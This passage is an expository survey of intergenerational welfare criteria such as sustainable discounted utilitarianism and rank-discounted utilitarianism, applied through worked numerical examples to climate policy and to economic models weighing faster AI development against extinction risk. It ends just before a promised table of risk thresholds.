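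*Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation* (2023) keeps the usual welfare criterion in DICE but measures the cost of climate damage and emissions cuts as a share of each generation's income. It proposes ways to finance the cuts so that no generation bears a disproportionate share. A generation could still be poorer than its parents under this approach, even if it bore only its fair share.

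All of these studies treat the world as a single economy, which hides the people most likely to face a poorer future. Dietz and Asheim mention farming communities on marginal land in Africa and people on low-lying coasts in South and Southeast Asia. Living standards in such places could fall while average world consumption rises steadily, and the people there may never receive large compensation payments. Dietz and Asheim expect the choice between SDU and DU to matter much more in a model that follows these groups separately, because SDU would in effect not discount their losses. They propose carrying out such an analysis with SDU or RDU.

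## A transition that leaves one generation poorer

Dietz and Asheim's results for climate policy depended on a few futures that ended in a lasting decline. But a decline can also be temporary. Sometimes a society can become permanently richer only by passing through a poor period, and the people who live through that period may see none of the gains. The standard growth models cannot be used to compare SDU, RDU and the Calvo criterion on this problem, because all three choose the same path in those models. A small example, which does not come from the literature, shows how they differ. Its scores follow directly from each criterion's formula.

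### One poor generation before lasting wealth

Suppose a society can stay as it is, with utilities (2, 2, 2, …), or start a transition that leads to (2, 0, 5, 5, …). Under the transition, generation 0 still has 2, generation 1 loses 2, and every later generation gains 3. A utility of 0 is simply a low level. The discount factor δ is 0.5. The steady stream scores 2 under every criterion, so the transition ranks higher if it scores more than 2.

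- **DU** gives half the weight to generation 0, a quarter to generation 1 and a quarter to everyone after them. The score is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 5 = 2.25.
- **SDU** works backward from W₂ = 5. Generation 1 is worse off than its future, so W₁ is the average of 0 and 5, or 2.5. Generation 0 has 2, which is less than 2.5, so it counts too, and W₀ = 2.25.
- **The Calvo criterion** takes the DU score from each generation's standpoint, which gives 2.25, then 2.5, then 5 for ever. The lowest is 2.25.
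- **RDU** first sorts the stream from worst off to best off, as (0, 2, 5, 5, …), and then discounts. The score is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 5 = 1.75.
- **The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion** puts a weight θ on the worst-off generation and 1 − θ on the DU score. The result is (1 − θ) × 2.25 + θ × 0, which is below 2 if θ is more than one ninth.
- **Maximin** looks only at the worst-off generation, so the score is 0.

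The second column shows the scores recalculated one period later, when only (0, 5, 5, …) remains of the transition. The steady stream still scores 2.

| Criterion | Transition, from generation 0 | Transition, from generation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DU, SDU and Calvo | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| RDU | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Mixed Bentham–Rawls | 2.25 × (1 − θ) | 2.5 × (1 − θ) |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 |

When DU and SDU give a stream the same score, as they do here, the Calvo criterion must give it that score too. The Calvo score is the lowest of the DU scores from all dates. The SDU score never exceeds any of these DU scores, so it cannot exceed the Calvo score, and the Calvo score cannot exceed the DU score from date 0.

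The transition ranks above the steady stream under DU, SDU and the Calvo criterion if δ is above 0.4, and under RDU if δ is above about 0.55. At δ = 0.9, only maximin and a mixed criterion with θ above about 0.53 still rank the steady stream higher.

### How SDU treats the poor generation

Under SDU, generation 0 has twice the weight of generation 1, although generation 1 is the poorest. Generation 0 keeps its weight because later wealth makes the future as a whole better off than generation 0. SDU therefore protects later generations from a lasting decline, but it can give a temporarily poor generation less weight than the richer one before it.

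If generations 0 and 1 swap places, the transition becomes (0, 2, 5, 5, …). Its SDU score is 1.75, so the steady stream now ranks higher, even though only the timing of the poverty has changed.

As in the earlier Pigou–Dalton example, sharing the burden lowers the SDU score. If generation 0 gives one unit of utility to generation 1, the transition becomes (1, 1, 5, 5, …) and its SDU score falls from 2.25 to 2, while its RDU score rises from 1.75 to 2. The two criteria also differ on how poor generation 1 may become. For the transition to beat the steady stream, generation 1's utility must be above −1 under SDU and above 0.5 under RDU.

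SDU does protect generation 1 if the later wealth is modest. In (2, 0, 3, 3, …), W₁ is only 1.5, so generation 0 is better off than its future and gets no weight. The SDU score is 1.5, compared with 1.75 under DU. If the people who would be poor and their parents both use SDU, they agree on whether to make the transition, because SDU is time consistent and generation 0 has 2 whatever happens.

### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

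Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, published in its final form in 2012, start from Rawls's concession that discounting can spare poor early generations heavy sacrifices. It does so only if the early generations are in fact the poor ones. They therefore attach the discount to a generation's place in the order of well-being, as the Gini measure of inequality and its generalisations do for people living at the same time:

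RDU welfare = (1 − δ) × (U₍₁₎ + δU₍₂₎ + δ²U₍₃₎ + …)

Here U₍₁₎ is the utility of the poorest generation, U₍₂₎ that of the second poorest, and so on.

Some streams cannot be sorted in this way. In (10, 1, 1, …), the generation with 10 should come last, but infinitely many generations are poorer, so there is no last place. Zuber and Asheim extend the formula with the limit inferior, the lowest level that a stream keeps returning to or approaching. If only finitely many generations are below that level, every generation above it counts as if it were at that level. If infinitely many are below it, only they count.

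The extension follows from equal treatment. Raising every second generation after the first from 1 to 10 gives (10, 1, 10, 1, …), which is at least as good as (10, 1, 1, …). Reordering the new stream can bring any number of its 1s, say ten, to the front. Raising everyone after those ten to 10 again makes nobody worse off, and gives a rising stream with a score of about 1.009. With more 1s at the front, the score comes as close to 1 as one likes. The original stream therefore cannot be better than a constant 1, so the rich generation adds nothing.

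For this reason, RDU and SDU evaluate lasting decline in the same way. Both give the stream (5, 3, 1, 1, …) a score of 1, and RDU satisfies HEF. RDU also gives the same scores as DU and SDU to streams that never fall, since these are already ordered from lowest to highest.

RDU has a firmer axiomatic basis than SDU. Zuber and Asheim keep Koopmans' independence conditions only for streams that never fall, where ordering generations by date is the same as ordering them by well-being. They add strong anonymity, the condition that reordering the generations in any way leaves a stream equally good. Only the extended RDU formula satisfies these conditions together with order, continuity, monotonicity and restricted dominance. Like the axioms behind SDU, they do not determine the value of δ.

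But δ now has a different meaning. Under DU, concern for fairness has conflicting implications, because a lower discount rate on utility treats generations more equally, while a higher η reduces inequality but raises the discount rate on consumption in a growing economy. Under RDU, a lower δ and a higher η both express a stronger dislike of inequality. A more inequality-averse society should therefore discount benefits to richer descendants more heavily. If some later generations will be poorer than the present, the discount rate on their consumption is negative. Zuber and Asheim conclude that an egalitarian who expects growth despite climate change should side with Nordhaus, who favours gradual emissions cuts, over Stern. An egalitarian who expects consumption to fall should want even stronger action than Stern does.

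The main drawback of RDU is that it is not time consistent. In the example, the steady stream ranks higher from generation 0's standpoint, but the transition ranks higher one period later, although nobody's prospects have changed. When generation 0 is counted, its utility of 2 is second in the order, so the rich generations rank third and beyond and have a combined weight of a quarter. Once generation 0 is no longer counted, their combined weight rises to a half.

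The delay before a transition matters even to a patient society. Suppose δ is 0.9 and some generations have 2 before the poor one arrives. RDU favours the transition if there are at most 24 of these generations. With 25 or more, RDU ranks the steady stream higher at the start, but the ranking will reverse as the transition comes closer. A society that plans by RDU can respond to this reversal by choosing only among plans that its successors will carry out, which Asheim calls sophisticated planning. In the example with δ = 0.5, generation 0 would have to expect the transition to go ahead unless it could bind generation 1.

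Zuber and Asheim show that this inconsistency causes no problems in the Ramsey and resource economies, where the best stream never falls. They accept that it could cause problems in other economies, and that it prevents economists from applying RDU with the step-by-step methods they normally use for decisions under uncertainty.

Strong anonymity also conflicts with a very mild principle, that a stream is better if every generation is better off. Zuber and Asheim compare these two streams:

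- ⅓, ⅔, ¼, ¾, ⅕, ⅘, …
- ¼, ⅓, ⅕, ⅔, ⅙, ¾, …

Every generation has more in the first stream, yet both streams contain the same numbers, so they must be equally good under strong anonymity. SDU also gives them equal scores, because both keep returning to levels near zero, so the example does not count in SDU's favour. RDU does satisfy Strong Pareto among streams that can be sorted from poorest to richest, including both streams in the transition example.

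### The Calvo criterion

The economist Guillermo Calvo proposed his criterion in 1978 to fix maximin, which discourages poor societies from saving. If the first generation is the poorest, any saving it does reduces the lowest utility, and the gains to its descendants do not count. Rawls himself found this unacceptable for countries with little capital, and suggested that people who care about their descendants might agree to save. Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta added this concern for descendants to maximin, but found that it led to plans that later generations would abandon.

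As HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains, Calvo objected to the way they had modelled concern for descendants. In his version, each generation cares about the next one's welfare, which already includes the next one's concern for the generation after it. Generation t's welfare is then wₜ, the DU score from its own standpoint, and the criterion applies maximin to these scores instead of to utilities:

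Calvo welfare is the lowest of w₀, w₁, w₂, …, where wₜ is the welfare of generation t, including its concern for its descendants. Maximin ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 4, 4, …), but Calvo's criterion reverses this ranking when the discount factor is 0.5, because the first stream scores 2 and the second scores 2.5. A poor generation may save because its children's prosperity is part of its own welfare.

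The same reasoning makes the transition look harmless. Generation 1 has a utility of 0, but its Calvo welfare is 2.5, higher than the 2 it would have in the steady stream. If parents care this much about their descendants, they may think the sacrifice worthwhile. If they don't, the criterion counts a satisfaction they never feel. Asheim also points out that the shape of U, which expresses society's dislike of inequality between generations under the other criteria, here reflects how each generation privately compares itself with its successors.

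Concern for descendants can also keep a generation's poverty from affecting the Calvo score when the descendants' wealth does not last. In (1, 5, 2, 2, …), the DU scores are 2.25, 3.5 and then 2 forever, so the Calvo score is 2, the same as if everyone had 2. The first generation's poverty does not lower the score because its rich children raise its welfare above the level of the distant future. SDU and RDU both give this stream 1.5.

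Asheim cites axiomatic derivations of SDU and RDU but none of the Calvo criterion. One can still check the formula against the conditions behind SDU. It satisfies HEF and all the others except independent future, which RDU also violates. The failure shows up in a choice between these two plans, again with δ = 0.5:

| Plan | Calvo score from generation 0 | Calvo score from generation 1 |
|---|---|---|
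| 0, 6, 3, 3, … | 2.25 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, … | 2 | 4 |

From generation 0's standpoint, its own welfare is the lowest in both plans, and the first plan raises it by making the next generation very rich. A period later, generation 0 no longer counts, and the permanent level of 3 becomes the lowest. Society would then switch to the second plan if it still could, whereas SDU favours the second plan throughout.

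Such reversals do not happen in every economy. Calvo proved that the best plan is time consistent in a standard growth model. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, found that a best plan under maximin is consistent in some cases but not in others. The exception in the exhaustible-resource economy comes from Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*.

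### The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, published in 2009, kept Chichilnisky's two conditions and added a third, which rules out maximin. They call maximin a dictatorship of the least advantaged, because nobody else's utility counts. A weighted average meets all three conditions:

welfare = (1 − θ) × discounted sum of utilities + θ × lowest utility

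The mixed criterion is an average that resembles the Chichilnisky criterion, with the lowest utility in place of far-future utility. The Chichilnisky criterion often has no best path because it rewards endless postponement. Under the mixed criterion, postponement counts against a path if it makes some generation poorer.

The moral argument for the average rests on Rawls's idea that the parties to a fair agreement represent family lines. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long observe that a family line is both a single unit and a group of people. As a unit, it resembles one person, who may reasonably discount their own future, but its members are separate people, and the least fortunate of them have a special claim. Someone choosing on behalf of a family line would therefore care about both the discounted sum and the lowest level.

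An example with a renewable resource illustrates the result. People gain utility both from harvesting the resource and from the stock that remains. If the stock starts at half its long-run level under DU, DU limits the first generation's consumption to 43% of its long-run level so that the stock can recover. Under the mixed criterion, the figure is close to 50%, and utility stays constant for about 18 generations before it rises. If the stock starts at four times its long-run DU level, utility falls for 120 generations under the mixed criterion and then settles 7.5% above the final level under DU. The mixed criterion thus makes a lasting decline smaller but does not rule it out.

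These calculations use a θ of 0.5 and a discount rate of 5%, at which the weights in the discounted sum add up to 20 instead of 1. When the sum is scaled as in DU, with weights that add up to 1, the same criterion gives the worst-off generation a weight of only about 4.8%, rather than the 50% that θ seems to imply. The meaning of θ depends on how the sum is scaled, and the family-line argument does not say what θ should be.

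Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle*, extend the results to a wide class of economies. If society is building up its stock, the gap between the richest and poorest generations is never larger under the mixed criterion than under DU. In a worked example, a higher θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens the initial period of equality. They see this as a way to specify Rawls's principle of just savings, under which early generations save until just institutions are secure and may then stop.

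The mixed criterion satisfies Strong Pareto, since the discounted sum rises whenever anyone gains. It is also continuous, so it must violate HEF. For example, with δ = 0.5 and θ below one third, it ranks (10, 1, 1, …) above (8, 2, 2, …). For any θ below 1, a large enough gain for a rich present generation outweighs a loss to poorer future generations.

Its protection is also narrow. The criterion gives extra weight only to the lowest utility level, so one past disaster removes the protection against another. Suppose an earlier generation has already had a utility of 0 and still counts. The choice is then between (0, 2, 2, 2, …) and (0, 2, 0, 5, 5, …). The lowest utility is 0 in both streams, so only the discounted sum matters, and the transition ranks higher for every θ below 1. RDU still favours the steady stream here, by 1 to 0.875, because the second generation at 0 also gets a high weight.

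Figuieres and colleagues note that plans under the mixed criterion are generally not time consistent. In the original example, the steady stream ranks higher at first if θ is above one ninth, but a period later only if θ is above one fifth. For any θ between these values, society would reject the transition at first and then prefer it a period later.

### Roemer's growth rule

John Roemer's rule, which he developed with Humberto Llavador and Joaquim Silvestre in work on climate change, also departs from maximin. It selects the feasible stream with the largest starting level Λ such that

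xₜ ≥ Λ(1 + g)ᵗ for every generation t

where g is a growth rate fixed in advance. If g is zero, the rule is maximin, and it selects the steady stream. If g is positive, neither stream in the example qualifies, because neither grows for ever, so the rule gives no answer.

Roemer allows growth because people want their children to be better off and will make sacrifices for that. He holds that a generation may waive its own right but not its successors'. The rule does not bear on the transition, but this view does, because whether the waiver is allowed depends on whether the choice belongs to generation 1 or to its parents.

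### The poorest generation or a poorer future

The formulas reflect a disagreement about who should get priority. One view gives priority to whoever is poorest, whenever they live. The other gives priority to the future if the future as a whole is worse off than the present, and otherwise allows some discounting.

One argument for giving priority to the poorest is that generation 1 gets nothing in return for its poverty. Its people do not live to enjoy the later wealth, and, as Rawls observed, later generations cannot help an earlier one. SDU would rank the transition below the steady stream if generation 0 were the poor one, and it is hard to see why living one period later should weaken anyone's claim. Zuber and Asheim consider equal treatment more fundamental than HEF. RDU satisfies both, so one can give priority to the poorest and still protect against lasting decline.

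A criterion can give priority to the poorest generation and still favour a transition that leaves one generation poorer, if later generations gain enough. If later generations have L instead of 5, SDU favours the transition when L is above 4, RDU when L is above 6, and the mixed criterion with θ = 0.5 when L is above 12. Only maximin never favours it, however large L is.

Those who look at the future as a whole can reply that temporary and permanent losses are different problems. A permanent decline leaves infinitely many people poorer than the present, and Asheim and colleagues needed only a weak equity principle, HEF, to give them priority. After a temporary decline, the future is richer than the present, and how much present and near-future people should sacrifice for it is an open question. Too much concern for the poorest generation could leave everyone after it at 2 instead of 5.

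They can also object that the RDU ranking depends on how well off generation 0 is, even though the transition does not affect that generation. RDU ranks the transition higher if generation 0 has less than 1 or more than 3, and the steady stream higher if it has between 1 and 3. It seems odd that generation 1 should become poor for its descendants' sake if its parents had 0 or 5, but not if they had 2. SDU ranks the transition higher in all these cases.

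This objection is hard to answer within RDU, because Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra's theorem shows that a criterion can combine equal treatment with independence from earlier generations only by giving up restricted dominance or continuity. Supporters of RDU have to accept that a generation's claim depends partly on how it compares with people whom the decision does not affect, and supporters of SDU that it depends partly on when the generation lives. Depending on the date seems worse in this example, because it halves the weight of the poorest people for a reason unrelated to their lives. But a society that expects to revisit its plans has good reason to value SDU's consistency.

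Neither view depends on who makes the choice. If generation 1 accepts poverty for its children's sake, it waives its own right, which Roemer thinks it may do. If generation 0 commits generation 1 to the transition in advance, it waives a right that belongs to its children. The stream is (2, 0, 5, 5, …) in both cases, so every criterion that ranks streams by utility alone gives both the same score.

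## Gains and extinction risk in economic models of faster AI

Faster development of AI could make people much richer within decades, but it could also kill everyone. In the earlier cases, every generation was sure to exist, and a policy could only make it richer or poorer. To evaluate faster AI, one must also decide how much better it is to be alive than dead. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; final version 2024) does this with standard economic tools, and later economists have built on its model.

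### The value of being alive

Jones uses the utility function

U(x) = ū + x^(1−η)/(1−η)

where x is consumption per person, with the present US average set at 1, and η again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If η is 1, log x replaces the last term. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When η is above 1, the last term is negative at every level of consumption, so without the constant ū everyone would be better off dead. The constant did not matter in the earlier cases because it adds the same amount to every outcome in which the same people live.

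Jones infers ū from the value that Americans place on avoiding death. A typical estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 for each remaining year. That is about six times average yearly consumption, which Jones puts at $40,000. To match this ratio, ū must be 6 if η is 1, 7 if η is 2, and 6.5 if η is 3.

With η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/x, where x is consumption as a multiple of the American average. The average American has a utility of 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. Utility reaches zero at one-seventh of average consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the function implies that people who live on less than that would be better off dead, which is absurd. Jones fits the constant to the average American, so the function is a poor guide to the lives of very poor people.

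### How much risk growth can justify

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it and, if it survives, consumption stays forever at the level it has reached.

Using AI for one more year raises all later consumption by 10%. It also carries a 1% chance of extinction, which would eliminate every later year of life. Each of those years is initially worth six years' consumption, so the expected loss equals 6% of later consumption. The gain is larger, so society should start using AI. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth 10, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop. How soon that happens depends on η.

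| η | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should not use AI at all under any of these values of η. Jones writes that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

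His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Welfare is a discounted sum of the utilities of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, the good outcome is immediate, unlimited consumption.

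Suppose η is 2. At Jones's discount rate, which is 2% a year including deaths, average utility without AI is 6.5, because ordinary growth already brings people closer to the maximum of 7. Unlimited consumption gives everyone 7. If r is the chance of extinction, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − r) × 7 is more than 6.5, so r must be below 7.1%. The table gives this cutoff for each case.

| η | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
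|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If η is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable in return for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing.

In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, so people live for 200 years on average. Extra wealth can only move people from 6.5 towards 7, but a longer life adds whole years at close to 7. The acceptable risk then exceeds one in four, even when η is 2 or 3.

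Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because extinction destroys an endless future. But if AI also halves the death rate, a low enough discount rate raises the cutoff above 90%. Jones gives a simpler example with constant births and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive, so a utilitarian who adds up their welfare would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. This conclusion depends on adding up years of life regardless of who lives them, and Jones notes that many people would not equate the death of a tenth of humanity with a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

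### Paying to make AI safer

The risk is fixed in these two models, so society can only accept or avoid it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. Welfare in his model is the expected lifetime utility of one representative person who cares only about their own life.

In the main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. A rough calculation shows why the best level of spending is so high. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

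Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of the inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the draws it was zero, because the risk was tiny or almost impossible to reduce. In the main result, people who care only about themselves already have reason to spend 15.8% of GDP, and including the welfare of one equally large future generation raises this to 29.5%.

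Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion in *The Paradox of Doom*. They derive the discount rate from the yearly risks of a person's own death (m) and of human extinction (M). A selfish person multiplies next year's utility by (1 − m)(1 − M) and does not care which risk might kill them. A family line that values all its members equally multiplies it only by 1 − M if its size stays constant, because births make up for deaths. In the long run, so does a planner who adds up everybody's welfare. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, the selfish person discounts by about 1.1% a year and the family by 0.1%.

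A family can therefore protect itself against individual deaths by reproducing, but it has no protection against extinction. When people come to believe that M is higher, they discount the future more and invest less in it. The paradox, Growiec and Prettner argue, is that this also weakens the incentive to prevent extinction.

In Jones's model, by contrast, the best spending share rises from 8.3% to 15.8% and then 23.2% as the risk rises from 0.5% to 1% and then 2%. He considers a one-time danger that spending can reduce, after which life goes on, whereas Growiec and Prettner derive their discount rates from a constant danger. They also allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower that danger. The paradox is therefore a good reason to expect less saving and investment in a dangerous world, but a weak reason to neglect a danger that society can remove.

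### Whether moving faster adds to the risk

In Jones's models, society is completely safe if it does without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption. If existing technology already carries some risk, a society that stops advancing faces that risk for ever, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Suppose the danger is 0.1% a year until society develops protective technology. The total risk is about 10% if that takes 100 years, and about 5% if it takes 50.

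Greater wealth can also lead to more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who follows DU by maximising expected discounted utility, which they interpret as either the welfare of a constant population or the total welfare of a growing one. The planner can give up some consumption to reduce extinction risk. While people are poor, the planner accepts more risk for the sake of growth. As they become richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1.

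In their illustration, the current risk is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. This gain depends on a planner who responds well and on safety measures that can keep up with technology.

The effect of faster progress on extinction risk also depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish the risk of having a technology (state risk) from the risk of developing a new one (transition risk). Faster progress shortens the period of state risk. If each new technology carries a fixed transition risk, faster progress only brings that risk forward, while stopping development could avoid it. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth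 increases both consumption and safety.

### The timing of advanced AI

Two papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to when society should build advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, more than the 40 they have now.

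The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Few people would accept this, so expected years of life cannot be all that matters. The cutoff also applies only to a choice between launching now and never. When Bostrom allows delay, waiting lowers the risk of a failed launch, but people die in the meantime. The best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if safety improves quickly and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves.

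Discounting tends to lengthen the delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries. Giving more weight to people who are worse off shortens it. Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how an AI company should divide its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable models and researching safety. He reports the value of services to customers and the risk of catastrophe separately rather than combining them in a welfare function. He counts at most five years of services and leaves out later generations. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which need not mean extinction.

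His scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one example, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops its models on the original schedule, the risk can fall to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. This assumes that safety research is at least as productive as the plan requires, and nobody has measured its productivity.

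Delay provides this protection only if safety improves enough in the meantime to reduce the total risk. Otherwise, as Gan notes, reaching the same capability more slowly means more months of exposure to existing models, while the danger from each new advance stays the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can recommend speed and Gan can recommend waiting largely because their models differ in what society does with the extra time.

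### Which generations gain

None of these papers uses SDU. Applying it requires the gains and risks for each generation, which the totals don't show. Jones does not give these figures, but they follow from his assumptions. Suppose η is 2 and AI raises growth from 2% to 10% but does not lengthen lives. For each date, the last column below shows the extinction risk at which a person living then has the same expected utility with AI as without it.

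| Years from now | Utility without AI | Utility with AI | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.18 | 6.63 | 6.8% |
| 25 | 6.39 | 6.92 | 7.6% |
| 50 | 6.63 | 6.99 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 6.86 | 7.00 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 6.98 | 7.00 | 0.3% |

Faster AI mainly benefits people in the next few decades, who are poorer than later generations would be with or without AI. People 200 years from now would be rich either way, so faster AI adds almost nothing to their utility, but extinction would eliminate all of it. Jones's overall cutoff of 4.9% lies between the high break-even risks for people in the near future and the low ones for people in the distant future.

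People alive today would also disagree about whether to accept the gamble. With η = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, and 13 years' consumption to someone who consumes twice the average. In Jones's first model, with 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the poorer person should accept the gamble, while the richer person should refuse it even at a 1% risk. This comparison assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

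### Could the transition make people poorer first?

Workers whom AI replaces could become poorer even while the economy grows. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) examines a household that cannot insure itself against this loss because it cannot buy shares in private AI companies. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently cautious household would pay to stop AI development, even if the winners gained enough to compensate the losers.

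Views differ on the gains so far. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports one expert's view that a lasting rise in productivity was under way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites studies in which generative AI made writers and customer-support staff more productive, especially the less skilled or experienced. It also cites an estimate of more modest near-term gains for the whole economy.

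Some harms have already appeared. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that demand from AI companies has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and therefore of consumer electronics. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, argues that the AI boom helps explain why the US economy has grown without adding many jobs, and that it draws investment away from other industries. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, reports that job creation was close to zero in 2025. He also notes that the labour force hardly grew, so the figure is not clear evidence that AI is replacing workers.

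The studies of employment and pay that Ruan reviews have mixed results. One found that AI adoption reduced employment in parts of the United States, while another found that employment in Europe grew in occupations exposed to AI. A third found that chatbots had little effect on earnings or working hours in their first years. These results do not suggest that a whole generation has become poorer. They also provide little evidence about the effects of much more capable AI, for which economists have described scenarios where wages rise, stagnate or collapse. Jones's models include only average consumption, which could grow rapidly even if wages collapsed.

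### How soon the danger could come

Nobody knows when the danger would come, but in these models it comes within decades at most. In his work on safety spending, Jones assumes it comes after ten years, and also tries five and twenty. In the AI Futures Project's example, the 75% risk falls within the 18 months after AI becomes able to fully automate software engineering. Other estimates are lower. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

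These figures are high compared with Jones's cutoffs. For η of 2 or 3, a 10% risk of extinction is too high if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if it also doubles lifespans. A 75% risk is too high in both cases. Even the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling of 1% a month for each company adds up to about 11% a year, far above the 2% yearly risk that is already too high in Jones's first model. However, a takeover might leave survivors, whose lives could be better or worse than death in Jones's terms.

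If the danger is five years away, it threatens nearly everyone alive today as well as all later generations. Even after discounting at 2% a year, a loss in five years keeps about 90% of its weight. People alive now would face the danger before receiving most of the gains from faster growth. After five years of 10% growth, consumption would be about 65% above today's level, compared with about 10% under ordinary growth.

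## Faster AI with a risk of extinction, ranked by each criterion

No published study appears to apply SDU or RDU to AI. The list of papers on Asheim's website, which runs to April 2026, includes none on the subject. Economists are still working out how to evaluate extinction. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) aims to bring extinction risk "further into economists' field of vision", with superintelligence as one of its two cases. The example below is therefore a new calculation, with invented utilities and scores calculated from each criterion's formula.

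### A slow path and a fast path

Suppose society can develop AI slowly and safely, which leads to utilities of (1, 2, 3, 3, …), or fast, which leads to (1, 4, 6, 6, …) if all goes well. On the fast path, humanity ends after generation 1 with probability p. The discount factor δ is again 0.5.

If humanity survives, utility never falls on either path. DU, SDU, RDU and the Calvo criterion all agree on such streams, so the slow path scores 1.75 and the fast path 3 under all four. The criteria can differ only over the outcome in which humanity ends. If B is the score of that outcome, the fast path has an average score of 3(1 − p) + Bp, and it ranks above the slow path when

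p < 1.25/(3 − B)

The people who developed SDU did not specify B. Asheim and Mitra assumed that every generation will exist, and Dietz and Asheim took the size of each generation as given. But when extinction is possible, the relevant choice may be between present consumption and "the mere existence of future generations", as Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) put it in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*.

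In the example, δ reflects only how much weight later people get if they live. Economists whose discount rate includes an allowance for extinction would have to remove that allowance first, or they would count the risk twice.

### Counting missing generations as zero

One simple approach is to assign a utility of 0 to every generation that never lives, so the bad outcome becomes the stream (1, 4, 0, 0, …).

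Under DU, this stream scores 1.5, and the fast path is better if p is below 83%. The threshold is this high because generations 0 and 1 carry three-quarters of the total weight, and both live before humanity ends.

Under SDU, generations 0 and 1 get no weight because they are better off than the endless zeros that follow. The extinction outcome therefore scores 0, and the fast path wins only if p is below 42%. SDU halves the acceptable risk because the good lives of the first two generations no longer make up for any of the loss.

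RDU and the Calvo criterion also give a score of 0. Zuber and Asheim's extended formula for RDU treats the stream as if everyone had 0. The Calvo score is 0 because the DU score is 0 from the standpoint of generation 2 and every later generation. This is an odd reason to lower the score, since no one in generation 2 exists to have a standpoint. If we counted only the standpoints of generations that live, the lowest score would be 1.5, and the Calvo cutoff would return to 83%.

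The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction under each criterion. For the ex post figures, each outcome is scored and the scores are then averaged. For the ex ante figures, each generation's utility is averaged across outcomes before the criterion is applied.

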